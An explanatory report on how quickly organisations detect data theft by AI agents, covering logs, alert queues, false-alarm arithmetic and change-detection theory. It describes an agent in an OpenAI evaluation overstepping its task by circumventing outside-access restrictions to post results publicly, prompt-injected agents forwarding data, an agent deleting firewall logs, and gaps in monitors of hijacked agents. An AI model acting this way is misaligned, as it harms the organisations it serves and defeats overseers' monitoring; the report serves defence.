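# How quickly an organisation would notice an AI agent taking its data

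## What it means for an agent to take data, and for an organisation to notice

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a company's own applications. Organisations give agents access to files, email accounts and networks because agents can do little useful work without it. The same access lets an agent send data out. Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation's control. Detection latency is the time from the first such transfer until a responsible person recognises it as exfiltration. It depends on which records the organisation keeps and whether anybody looks at them, and some thefts are never noticed.

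Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT. An agent that steals data therefore leaves mostly familiar kinds of record. The differences are in who or what is acting, and how normal the activity looks.

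### From a tool call to a transfer

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents from workflows in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. A workflow follows steps that a programmer has fixed in code, while in an agent the model directs its own steps and use of tools. A workflow's owner could in principle list in advance every file it will open and every address it will contact, but an agent's owner usually can't. New behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of trouble in an agent than in a conventional program.

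The model produces only text. When a step needs a tool, the model's reply contains a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. Anthropic describes agents as typically just this loop. To read a file, the program opens it, and the operating system handles this like any other file read. To fetch a web address, the program opens a network connection. To send a message, the program calls the email or chat service, which delivers the message from its own servers, so the machine running the agent may never contact the recipient.

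Many models run on a provider's servers, so an agent using one has to send the text of a file to the provider before the model can work on it. Even an agent doing its job properly therefore sends company data out over encrypted connections. Only authorisation separates that traffic from theft, and because authorisation depends on contracts and permissions, an organisation can't tell whether a transfer was authorised by counting the bytes sent.

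The usual technical definition of exfiltration is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", which comes from NIST, the American standards body, and is repeated in OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025). A narrower definition that counts only data leaving the organisation would exclude some serious failures. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, reports that an agent at Meta acted without approval and exposed sensitive company and user data to employees for about two hours. Under the narrower definition, this was an internal exposure and not exfiltration, because the people who gained access were inside the company.

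### Four situations

**An outside attacker runs the agent.** *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the security researchers at OALABS, describes an attacker who broke into a server belonging to a friend of the group and used it to attack others. The attacker's working directory showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drove most of those attacks, with some help from OpenAI's Codex. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, both agents ran from full local installations, so the investigators could read the session logs, prompts and tool use. This record was unusually good, but it was on the compromised server, where the companies under attack could not have read it. A victim in this position has to work from the traces on its own devices, accounts and network.

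**Hidden instructions mislead the organisation's own agent.** In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. If the text instead told the agent to forward a folder of invoices to an outside address, the agent would exfiltrate the data using its own account and permissions. In a related scenario from the same guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and acts through the agent's privileges. A trusted identity performed each action, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection is delayed.

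**An employee uses an agent to take data.** Quinn Emanuel (2026), a law firm, warns that a person can now locate, obtain and exfiltrate a trade secret in a conversation with an AI. The output may be a summary that looks nothing like the original file, so controls that work by recognising the original's wording could miss it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) covers Capconvert v. Brown, in which an employer sued a former employee and his new company over trade secrets. In July 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California found that the defendants had violated a restraining order by continuing to operate AI agents that had been developed using the employer's information or still had access to it. The finding does not settle the underlying claim of theft, but it shows that when an agent has continuing access, there may be no single suspicious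 download to find.

**An agent exceeds its task without an attacker or employee intending it.** In an internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model to report its results only in Slack. The benchmark's public instructions called for a submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. According to OpenAI's account, reported by IT Brief, the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access and then posted the material to the public repository.

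These situations can produce the same upload, and an investigator may be unable to tell them apart from a network log alone, but the other warning signs differ. An outside attacker may log in from an unfamiliar machine or at a strange hour. With a misled agent or a dishonest employee, the account and the machine are the expected ones, so an investigator has to ask whether the destination, the amount or the choice of files makes sense. An agent that has overstepped its task may leave a complete and accurate log of what it did, but the log helps only if someone reads it.

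### One upload and the records it can leave

An agent on an employee's laptop might take data by ordinary means, such as reading a customer list and uploading it to a file-sharing site that the company does not use.

1. **The tool call.** The program around the model receives a request to read the file. If it keeps a session log, the log can hold the prompt, the name of the tool, the inputs and the time.

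2. **The file read.** The laptop is an endpoint, the general word for a machine on which programs run. Its operating system or security software can record which process opened which file, provided that someone has switched on that kind of recording. If the list lives in a cloud application instead, the application's audit log can show a download under the account the agent used.

3. **The DNS lookup.** The upload tool has the name of the site but needs a numerical address to connect to. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into network addresses. The laptop sends its question to a resolver, the server that answers such lookups, and the resolver can log the time, the device and the name, or refuse to answer. In an ordinary transfer the lookup contains none of the customer list. There may also be no fresh lookup, if the laptop still remembers the address from an earlier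 visit.

4. **The encrypted connection.** The laptop connects to that address and the two ends agree on encryption. A firewall can record the addresses, the start time and the duration, and a web proxy, a server that relays web traffic, can often add the name of the site. Neither can read what follows unless the organisation has set up its equipment to decrypt the traffic.

5. **The upload.** The contents of the file leave. The firewall or proxy can count the bytes going out. A data loss prevention (DLP) tool, which inspects outgoing content and warns about or blocks sensitive data, can recognise customer records if it sits where the content is still readable. The file-sharing site will probably have its own log of the upload, but the company has no automatic right to see it.

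Security teams call such records telemetry and usually gather them in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and runs detection rules over them. A rule might look for a large upload to a site that no one in the company has used before. No single record in the list proves theft. The file read shows that the agent had the content but gives no destination. The lookup gives only a destination, so an analyst learns much more by matching it to a file read on the same device at nearly the same time.

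Each step can leave a record, but may not. ASD's ACSC notes that tools may operate outside what an agent system monitors, and that agents' logs tend to be very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to extract a meaningful signal. Records can also be deleted. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent has enough permission to do both.

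### What "detected" can mean

An incident has five key moments. The *first transfer* is when data first leaves without authorisation. The *first signal* is the earliest record, anywhere, that could have revealed it. An *alert* is a notice that a detection rule or model sends to a person or a response system. *Recognition* is when a responsible person understands that data is being or has been taken. *Containment* is when the transfer can no longer continue.

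The times below are invented, and continue the example of the customer list.

| Time | What happens | Moment | Time since first transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 02:14 | The upload begins | First transfer | 0 |
| Monday 02:14 | The resolver's log already holds a lookup for an unfamiliar site | First signal | Under a minute |
| Monday 11:30 | A scheduled SIEM rule flags the upload | Alert | 9 hours 16 minutes |
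| Tuesday 16:00 | An analyst opens the alert and confirms that customer data left | Recognition | 37 hours 46 minutes |
| Tuesday 16:40 | The analyst revokes the agent's access and blocks the site | Containment | 38 hours 26 minutes |

How quickly the company detected the theft depends on what counts as detection. Someone reconstructing events afterwards could say "within a minute", because the evidence existed by then. A vendor describing its product's performance might count to the alert and say nine hours, while the analyst's manager would say a day and a half. All three answers are honest, but the longest is more than two thousand times the shortest. Detection latency ends only at recognition, because until then no one at the company knows there is anything to stop. The gaps between evidence, alert and recognition have separate causes, such as logs that arrive late, rules that run on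 a schedule and alerts that wait in a queue.

Real incidents don't always follow this order. The lookup normally comes a moment before the upload it serves, so the first signal can slightly precede the first transfer. A DLP tool may cut off an upload partway through before anyone reads its notice, so containment comes before recognition. There may also be no alert, and the company may instead hear of the theft from a customer, a journalist or the thief. It then reaches recognition without having used the earlier signal.

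### When the legal clock starts

These terms can matter in practice because the law sets deadlines for reporting a breach. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an organisation must notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when the data is taken. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, explains in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that an organisation is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

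That is close to recognition, so in the example the 72-hour clock would start on Tuesday at about 16:00 and run out at about the same time on Friday, more than four and a half days after the customer list was taken. A company could take months to notice a theft and still report it on time, so the 72-hour figure does not show how quickly organisations detect theft.

The EDPB distinguishes awareness from the "initial alert", the point at which an organisation suspects an incident that may involve personal data. An alert in the table, by contrast, is only a notice from a rule. After the initial alert, the organisation may investigate for a short period without counting as aware. If an outsider shows that they have received a customer's data by mistake, the evidence is clear and the organisation is aware at once, but it may first check its systems if someone has only forwarded a suspicious email.

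The guidelines mostly prevent an organisation from putting off the deadline by leaving its alerts unopened. It must act on any initial alert, and if it fails to act in time and a breach did occur, authorities could treat this as a failure to notify. Under the guidelines' interpretation, the law also requires measures to establish "immediately" whether a breach has taken place.

Agents often run on a supplier's service. A supplier that processes personal data on an organisation's behalf must report a breach to the organisation without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no limit in hours. The EDPB considers the organisation aware, in principle, once the supplier has told it. The supplier can therefore recognise a breach well before the organisation's 72 hours start.

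The deadline may change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that would extend it to 96 hours and require reporting only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. This is not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position.

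## How detection time is made up

The customer list in the earlier example left the company at 02:14 on Monday, and nobody there understood this until 16:00 on Tuesday. A delay like that is the sum of several shorter ones:

detection latency = time to first signal + log delivery + wait for the rule to run + time in the alert queue + investigation

The time to first signal runs from the first transfer until a record exists that could reveal the transfer. Log delivery is the time it takes for that record to reach a place where the organisation can search it. A detection rule then has to run, the alert has to reach the front of a queue, and an analyst has to work out what it means.

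The time to first signal is often close to zero, because a file read or a DNS lookup usually leaves a record as the transfer begins. But it can be very long if an agent sends files to its usual model provider over its usual connection, because the records may look like ordinary work until somebody misuses the data. If no log covers the transfer, or no rule searches the log, the sum can't be completed. A figure calculated this way therefore covers only the thefts that the organisation's own monitoring catches, and will tend to make the organisation look better at detection than it is.

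### How long logs take to arrive

Cloud logs reach the customer after a delay, because the provider first collects events from many servers and bundles them. The large providers publish rough figures for this delay. The table draws on AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, *Flow log records* and *Timing of firewall log delivery*, Microsoft's *Search the audit log* and Google's *Data retention and lag times*. CloudWatch Logs and S3 are two places where an AWS customer can have logs delivered.

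| Log | What it records | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Requests to AWS services | About 5 minutes on average |
| AWS VPC Flow Logs | Addresses, ports and byte counts of network traffic | Up to 10 minutes of collection by default, then about 5 minutes to CloudWatch Logs or 10 to S3 |
| AWS Network Firewall | Traffic that the firewall handles | 3 to 6 minutes on average to CloudWatch Logs, 8 to 12 to S3 |
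| Microsoft 365 audit, core services | Activity in Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams | Typically 60 to 90 minutes |
| Google Workspace: Drive, Gmail, Gemini | Activity in files, email and Google's AI assistant | A couple of minutes |
| Google Workspace Studio | User and agent activity in automated workflows | A couple of minutes |
| Google Workspace: OAuth tokens | Third-party applications' access to account data | A couple of hours |
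| Google Takeout | Bulk exports of account data | Near real time for the start, up to many days for the finish |

AWS does not guarantee the CloudTrail figure, Microsoft does not commit to a specific time, and Google warns that in rare cases it may not report an event at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Audit and Logging* gives a much wider range for Microsoft 365, from 30 minutes to 24 hours. One Google help page gives a delay of up to a few hours for login events, while another gives a couple of minutes.

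The OAuth row matters for agents in particular because an employee who connects an outside agent to a work account would normally create a record in this log. OAuth is the mechanism behind the "allow this app to access your account" screen, and Google says its token log records each time someone authorises a third-party application to reach contacts, calendars or Drive files. The security team may not see that record for two hours, but the Drive log could show the same agent's downloads within minutes. The delay therefore matters less if a faster log covers the same theft and somebody has written a rule to detect it.

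Some of these logs were never meant for catching a theft in progress. AWS's *How do I monitor traffic in my VPC with flow logs?* advises customers to use flow logs only for analysis and troubleshooting. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, treats the Microsoft 365 audit log as a way to reconstruct past events rather than a tool for live monitoring.

### A 20-minute transfer, noticed after an hour

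Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes uploading files. The upload leaves a signal immediately, but the log takes 5 minutes to arrive. A rule searches the log every 15 minutes. The log can arrive at any point between two runs, so the wait for the next run is up to 15 minutes, and 7.5 on average. The alert then spends 20 minutes in the queue, and the investigation takes 30.

0 + 5 + 7.5 + 20 + 30 = 62.5 minutes

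By then the transfer has been over for more than 40 minutes. The delay isn't due to carelessness, and many security teams would be pleased to detect a transfer within an hour. If the only evidence were in the Microsoft 365 audit log, which takes 60 to 90 minutes to deliver records, the total would be 117.5 to 147.5 minutes. Running the detection rules more often would cut that by at most 7.5 minutes on average.

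The wait for the rule can be longer than half an interval, however, because a scheduled rule can miss events that arrive late in the log. Microsoft says scheduled rules are by far the most common kind in Sentinel, its SIEM. Each run searches a fixed stretch of recent data, the look-back period. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that looks back five minutes and an event that arrives two minutes late. The rule runs before the event has arrived. By the next run, the event is more than five minutes old, so the search leaves it out and the rule never fires, even though the event is now in the log.

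Sentinel's scheduled rules include a five-minute delay to allow for late logs. Microsoft also offers near-real-time rules, which run every minute with a two-minute delay and select events by when they arrived instead of when they happened. Each customer can have at most 50 of these rules, so a security team has to decide which thefts it most wants to catch quickly.

In Google's SIEM, a late log delays detection by hours rather than preventing it. Google's *Understand rule detection delays* describes a rule that links two events, at 9:03 and 9:05 a.m. The record of the earlier event arrives an hour late and misses the scheduled run. The system searches the same period again about four hours later, so the detection appears at around 2 p.m., five hours after the events. A log that omits its time zone can cause a similar delay even if it arrives promptly, because the system may read a New York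 timestamp as one from five hours earlier.

More convincing evidence also tends to take longer to produce. In Google's system, a rule about a single event, such as a lookup of a forbidden site, usually produces a result within 5 minutes of the log's arrival. A rule that combines events, such as a file read followed by an upload or a DNS lookup matched to a file read, runs every 10 minutes or every hour, or once a day if it covers a period of ten days. It can't produce a result until the whole period it covers has passed.

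### What automation can shorten

An organisation can choose the faster delivery route for a log, or shorten the collection period for flow logs from ten minutes to one, but it can't make a provider deliver logs sooner than the provider's system allows. It could save more time in the queue and the investigation, which account for 50 of the 62.5 minutes in the example and both depend on how much work a person has to do.

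*SherAgent* (2026), which introduces a system for automated attack investigation, reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert, and hundreds of such alerts remained each day after filtering. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts a day would take 75 hours of analysts' time.

Software can take over part of the work of reviewing alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. Language-model agents can also gather the evidence themselves. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents, one agent recognised 97.1% of real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alerts. The paper gives typical figures of 85 to 90% and 70 to 80%, respectively, for experienced analysts under time pressure.

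Even a perfect investigating agent would only remove the delay after an alert appears. Suppose the company lets software cut off the access of an agent taking data as soon as there is an alert, without waiting for a person. In the worked example, that happens after 12.5 minutes on average, when a steady 20-minute upload is already more than 60% complete. If the Microsoft 365 audit log is the only source, its records arrive after the upload has finished.

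Blocking an action when it is attempted avoids the delays that make up detection time, because the decision happens before the data moves. The program that carries out an agent's tool calls can refuse to send a file to an unapproved address, and a resolver can refuse to answer a lookup. Neither depends on logs arriving or a scheduled rule running. The drawback is that the program must decide using only the information available at that moment, which may be a single request, without waiting to see whether ten more follow. Mistakes are also more disruptive, because a false block stops somebody's work while a false alert takes up an analyst's time. If a check wrongly stopped 1% of 10,000 daily sessions, about 100 legitimate tasks would fail every day, and employees would soon ask for the check to be removed. Blocking works best for actions that legitimate work almost never requires.

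### What false alarms cost

A company can shorten its detection time by making its rules more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. Because thefts are rare, most alarms are likely to be false, and staff have to spend time investigating them.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of them malicious. Its detector flags 99% of malicious sessions and 1% of harmless ones. On average it produces 0.99 true alerts a day and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false ones, so about 1% of the alerts are true. If each alert takes 10 minutes to review, analysts spend nearly 17 hours a day on them.

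The general formula for the share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call precision, is

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of sessions that are malicious, T the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, F controls almost everything. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% leaves precision at about 1%, while lowering the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

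| False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Analyst time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 1% | 16.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 11 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| 0.01% | 2 | 50% | 20 minutes |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued from this arithmetic that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. The fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alert by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare attacks are.

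False alarms add to detection time by lengthening the queue. An analyst who works eight hours a day and spends 10 minutes on each alert can handle 48 a day. If 101 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 53 a day, and after five days it holds about 265 alerts, more than five days' work. The 20-minute queue in the worked example is realistic only for a team that can keep up with its alerts.

Real queues can be far worse. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a business justification, so better pattern-matching alone would not have removed them. Agents are likely to cause more alerts of this kind, because an authorised upload and a theft can look the same. A tired team may respond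 by adding permanent exceptions to the alert rule. If one of those exceptions covers an agent's account, a later theft through that account raises no alert and may never be detected.

Automated triage reduces analysts' workload but can dismiss real attacks. If the agent in *SIR-Bench* kept its error rates on the 101 daily alerts, about 28 would remain for people to read, which is less than five hours' work. But the chance of missing the malicious session would rise from 1% to about 4%. Human analysts with the accuracy that the paper gives would miss it more often. The calculation is optimistic because about 60% of the alerts in that test were real attacks, a far higher share than in real queues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) measures both the share of attacks that a triage system wrongly dismisses and the share of alerts it passes to analysts. Both measures are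 needed because a system that dismissed every alert would leave analysts with no work but catch no attacks.

Detectors built for agents have the same problem, and their published results tend to hide it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. It then tested detectors at lower attack rates. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If its error rates held at one attack in 10,000 sessions, the ratio would be about 2,500 to one.

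Planted fake tools and credentials avoid much of this, since no legitimate process should touch them. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that such traps caught at least 90.7% of successful attacks on commercial models without false alarms. With most other signals, an organisation must either react to weak evidence or wait for more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same choice in ordinary intrusion detection, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

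### How much evidence is enough

Statisticians formalise this choice as quickest change detection. A detector receives observations one at a time, such as an agent's tool calls. At some unknown moment, the behaviour changes from normal to malicious. The detector should raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change, while rarely raising one before it.

The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises when an observation is more likely under malicious behaviour than under normal behaviour, and falls when the reverse is true. The size of each change is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The score never falls below zero, so a long innocent history can't offset a later theft. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

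Suppose that 10% of an agent's tool calls normally contact an unfamiliar address, and that the share rises to 25% during a theft. Each call to an unfamiliar address adds ln(0.25/0.10), or about 0.92, to the score, and any other call subtracts about 0.18. During normal work the score drifts down and stays near zero. During the theft most calls still lower the score, but it rises by about 0.09 a call on average, so detecting the theft takes a long run of calls rather than a single one.

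That average gain per observation is the divergence, D, between malicious and normal behaviour (its full name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is zero when the two look identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The other quantity is γ, the mean number of observations between false alarms. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that no detector can do better, in the worst case and for large γ, than a delay of roughly

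delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

and that Page's method approaches this limit, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes as the first of its kind. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives an intuitive reading of the formula. The permitted rate of false alarms fixes how much evidence the detector must collect, ln(γ), and each observation supplies D of it on average.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. With γ = 10,000 and D = 0.1, the delay is 9.21/0.1, or about 92 observations. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 23 more observations, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. Halving D doubles the delay. A security team therefore gains more from records that clearly separate theft from normal work than from repeatedly adjusting the threshold.

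The time needed to collect 92 observations depends on what the detector measures. If it checks each tool call and the agent makes one every two seconds, this takes about three minutes. If it checks only the daily total of bytes sent, it takes three months. Log delivery, the queue and the investigation add to this time.

A γ of 10,000 is also less strict than it sounds. If the 10,000 daily sessions contain 50 tool calls each, the detector makes 500,000 observations a day and would raise roughly 50 false alarms. Cutting that to about one a day requires a γ of 500,000, which increases the delay to about 131 calls, more than the 50 in a session. The detector could combine evidence from several sessions by the same agent, but if a theft is confined to one session, the expected delay fits within it only if D is at least 0.26.

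### Where agents break the formula

The formula gives the shortest delay the best detector could achieve under favourable conditions, and practical detectors are much slower. Itkin measured this gap in detectors that look for the point where a language model begins to make things up. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the shortfall came from the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the evidence available in the data. This report has no comparable measurement for data theft by agents, but the 92 observations should probably be read as a minimum. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms to running agents, but only to detect four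 deliberately narrow kinds of failure, which do not include theft.

The classical formula assumes that observations are independent, but each of an agent's tool calls depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent that opens an unfamiliar folder may read 30 files in a row, and if a detector counts these as 30 separate pieces of evidence, the confidence it calculates will rise too quickly. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes extensions of the theory that handle dependent observations. These still require a model of how the observations depend on one another, which an organisation would have to build for its own agents.

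The formula also assumes that malicious behaviour, once it starts, continues in the same way for long enough to measure, but a theft may consist of one upload. A single enormous upload to an unknown site may provide enough evidence for an alarm, but if the upload looks ordinary, the detector has no second observation to use. The delay can also grow faster against an opponent who adapts to the detector's false-alarm limit. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that it can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm.

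The hardest assumption to meet is that the detector has an accurate baseline of normal behaviour. An agent's behaviour can change for legitimate reasons, such as when its owner gives it a new task, connects a new tool or switches to a new model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn, drift or face adaptive inputs. An outdated baseline will cause false alarms about a new tool, but updating it too readily may lead the detector to classify a slow theft as normal.

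Abbasi and colleagues found that an old baseline can fail badly when an agent uses new tools. When fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test involved tools from the training data, the ranking of their detectors reversed. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this, but no detector trained on agent sessions from one benchmark did better than chance on the other. A monitor that needs no such training, and no baseline of normal behaviour, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the set where the trained detectors had failed. It uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It still performs poorly when attacks are rare. At a 2% attack rate, the version that ran on an open model would raise more than nine false alerts for every true one.

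## Published figures on the speed of theft and of detection

Several security companies publish yearly figures from real break-ins on how long theft or detection takes, and these range from under two hours to six months. Much of the variation arises because the companies use different start and end points. Only one of the headline figures in the five main reports measures the time from theft to detection, and none covers AI agents separately.

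### From break-in to theft

The figure that gets the most attention is 72 minutes, the time from an intruder's first access to the data leaving in the fastest cases. It comes from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents that the company's response team investigated in over 50 countries. FIR Risk's *72 Minutes*, a commentary on the findings, says these cases are the fastest 25% of attacks and that the figure a year earlier was 285 minutes. At least three quarters of the intrusions therefore took longer than 72 minutes. Palo Alto Networks' own summary gives no median.

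A typical intrusion seems to be much slower. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) draws on 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, and gives the time from the start of the attack to the theft as 78.83 hours, a little over three days. Sophos doesn't say whether this figure is a mean or a median, but the corresponding figure from Sophos (2025), 72.98 hours, was a median.

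Palo Alto Networks credits AI with speeding up attacks. The Sophos figures show no speed-up. The typical theft came slightly later than the year before, though the two editions may not cover exactly the same kinds of attack. Both findings could be true if the fastest attackers have become much faster while most have not.

Defenders have a chance to catch intruders before a theft because intruders leave traces while they look for data. Sophos found that they first tried to reach Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts, after a median of 3.4 hours. That would typically leave about three days to catch them before any data left. An agent misled by hidden instructions can skip these steps because it already has the access it needs, so there is no break-in to detect and the theft may be the first suspicious event.

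### From theft to detection

Sophos reports that data theft occurred 1.87 hours before detection, compared with a median of 2.7 hours in the previous edition. This interval is the closest published equivalent to detection latency. It is encouragingly short, and of the same order as the 62.5 minutes in the earlier worked example. There are three reasons not to expect an agent's theft to be detected as quickly.

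Published detection times end when someone detects the attack, which may be before anyone knows that data has left. A company might find an intruder on its network on Monday and learn about the stolen files on Thursday, or never. Sophos confirmed data theft in 49.77% of its ransomware cases (those in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment) and considered it possible in about another 4%. Missing firewall logs caused much of this uncertainty.

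Ransomware victims also notice when criminals encrypt their files, even if nobody saw the files being copied first. Sophos gives one figure for all types of attack, so thefts without encryption may take much longer to detect than that figure suggests. If an agent forwarded a folder of invoices to the wrong address, there would be no encryption or ransom note to alert the organisation.

Finally, an investigator can only tell when a theft happened if a record of it survives. Sophos found that some firewalls kept their logs for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. If a company notices a theft after a month, the log may be gone, and the case can't be included in the average. The thefts with known dates are therefore probably the ones that companies noticed soonest.

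### From break-in to detection

Most incident-response firms report dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. Sophos gives a median of three days.

The two companies' figures cover different victims. About 69% of Sophos's cases came from customers of its managed detection and response service, whose staff monitor customers' systems continuously. The median for those cases was two days, compared with five for customers who called in its incident-response team. Most of the organisations were also small, with 84% having fewer than 1,000 employees.

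Mandiant's cases include a good deal of espionage, where the intruder wants to stay hidden. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers are probably the closest human comparison to a company's own agent, because they have valid accounts and much of what they do is the work they were hired for. If agents that take data are as hard to spot as these workers, detection would take months.

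IBM's annual study gives the longest times. In the latest edition, 602 breached organisations took a mean of 183 days to identify the breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 days in total (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026).

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* has by far the largest sample, with more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, as Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes. The table omits Verizon's report because its headline findings concern how intruders get in, such as through unpatched software, and include no time to detection.

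| Interval | Figure | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to theft | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter of cases | Palo Alto Networks, over 750 incidents |
| Break-in to theft | 78.83 hours | Unlabelled; a median in 2025 | Sophos, 661 cases |
| Theft to detection of the attack | 1.87 hours | Unlabelled; a median in 2025 | Sophos, same cases |
| Break-in to detection | 3 days | Median | Sophos, same cases |
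| Break-in to detection | 14 days | Median | Mandiant, investigations in 2025 |
| Breach to identification | 183 days | Mean | IBM's 2026 study, via SecureWorld, 602 organisations |
| Identification to containment | 64 days | Mean | IBM's 2026 study, same organisations |

The rows can't be combined. For example, subtracting 72 minutes from 14 days doesn't show that stolen data is usually gone for almost two weeks before anyone notices. The two figures come from different victims, and 72 minutes describes the fastest cases while 14 days is the median.

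### Why 14 days and 183 days can both be right

A few very long delays can raise the mean a lot but barely affect the median, which is the middle value. Suppose seven companies take 1, 3, 7, 14, 60, 300 and 896 days to detect a break-in. The median is 14 days and the mean is 183. Both published figures can therefore come from the same seven cases, and the difference between them is almost entirely due to the two slowest companies.

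The example is invented, and the real gap has other causes. Mandiant's figure covers only targeted attacks, while IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) also covers breaches caused by human error (26%) and IT failures (23%), with malicious or criminal attacks causing the other 51%. If an employee accidentally leaves a database open to the internet, there may be no intruder whose activity could set off an alarm.

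The two organisations also collect their data differently. Mandiant's investigators reconstruct what happened from the evidence on a victim's systems. IBM's figures come from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that interviewed 3,470 people with first-hand knowledge of the breaches for the 2025 edition. The mean time to identify a breach was 178 days when it started with a denial-of-service attack, 192 days for phishing and 167 days for system errors. The first figure looks odd, because a denial-of-service attack overwhelms a service until it stops working, and customers tend to complain immediately. The attacks may have distracted attention from a theft that took months to find, but such similar figures for such different causes suggest that the interviews don't measure differences in speed very precisely.

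The medians are a better guide to how long a typical intruder goes unnoticed, but the mean is more useful for estimating total harm, because a theft that continues for two years can do far more damage than one that lasts a day. Neither gives the probability that a company will notice within, say, 24 hours, which its managers often want to know.

### Who notices first

About half of the victims in both the Mandiant and IBM samples learned about the breach from someone else. In Mandiant's investigations, the organisation itself first found evidence of the attack in 52% of cases, an outside party such as the police or another company notified it in 34%, and the attacker notified it in 14%. In IBM's 2025 study, which used a different method, the organisations' own security teams and tools identified 50% of breaches, well-meaning third parties 31% and attackers 19%. Sophos and the Palo Alto Networks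 summary do not report these shares.

Organisations tend to learn of an intrusion later when an outsider reports it than when they find it themselves. A summary of Mandiant's findings on longform.social gives a median dwell time of 25 days for intrusions reported by outsiders and nine days for those the organisation found. The difference in IBM's figures is proportionally much smaller, with a mean of 172 days to identify breaches that the organisation's own team found, compared with 181 for all breaches.

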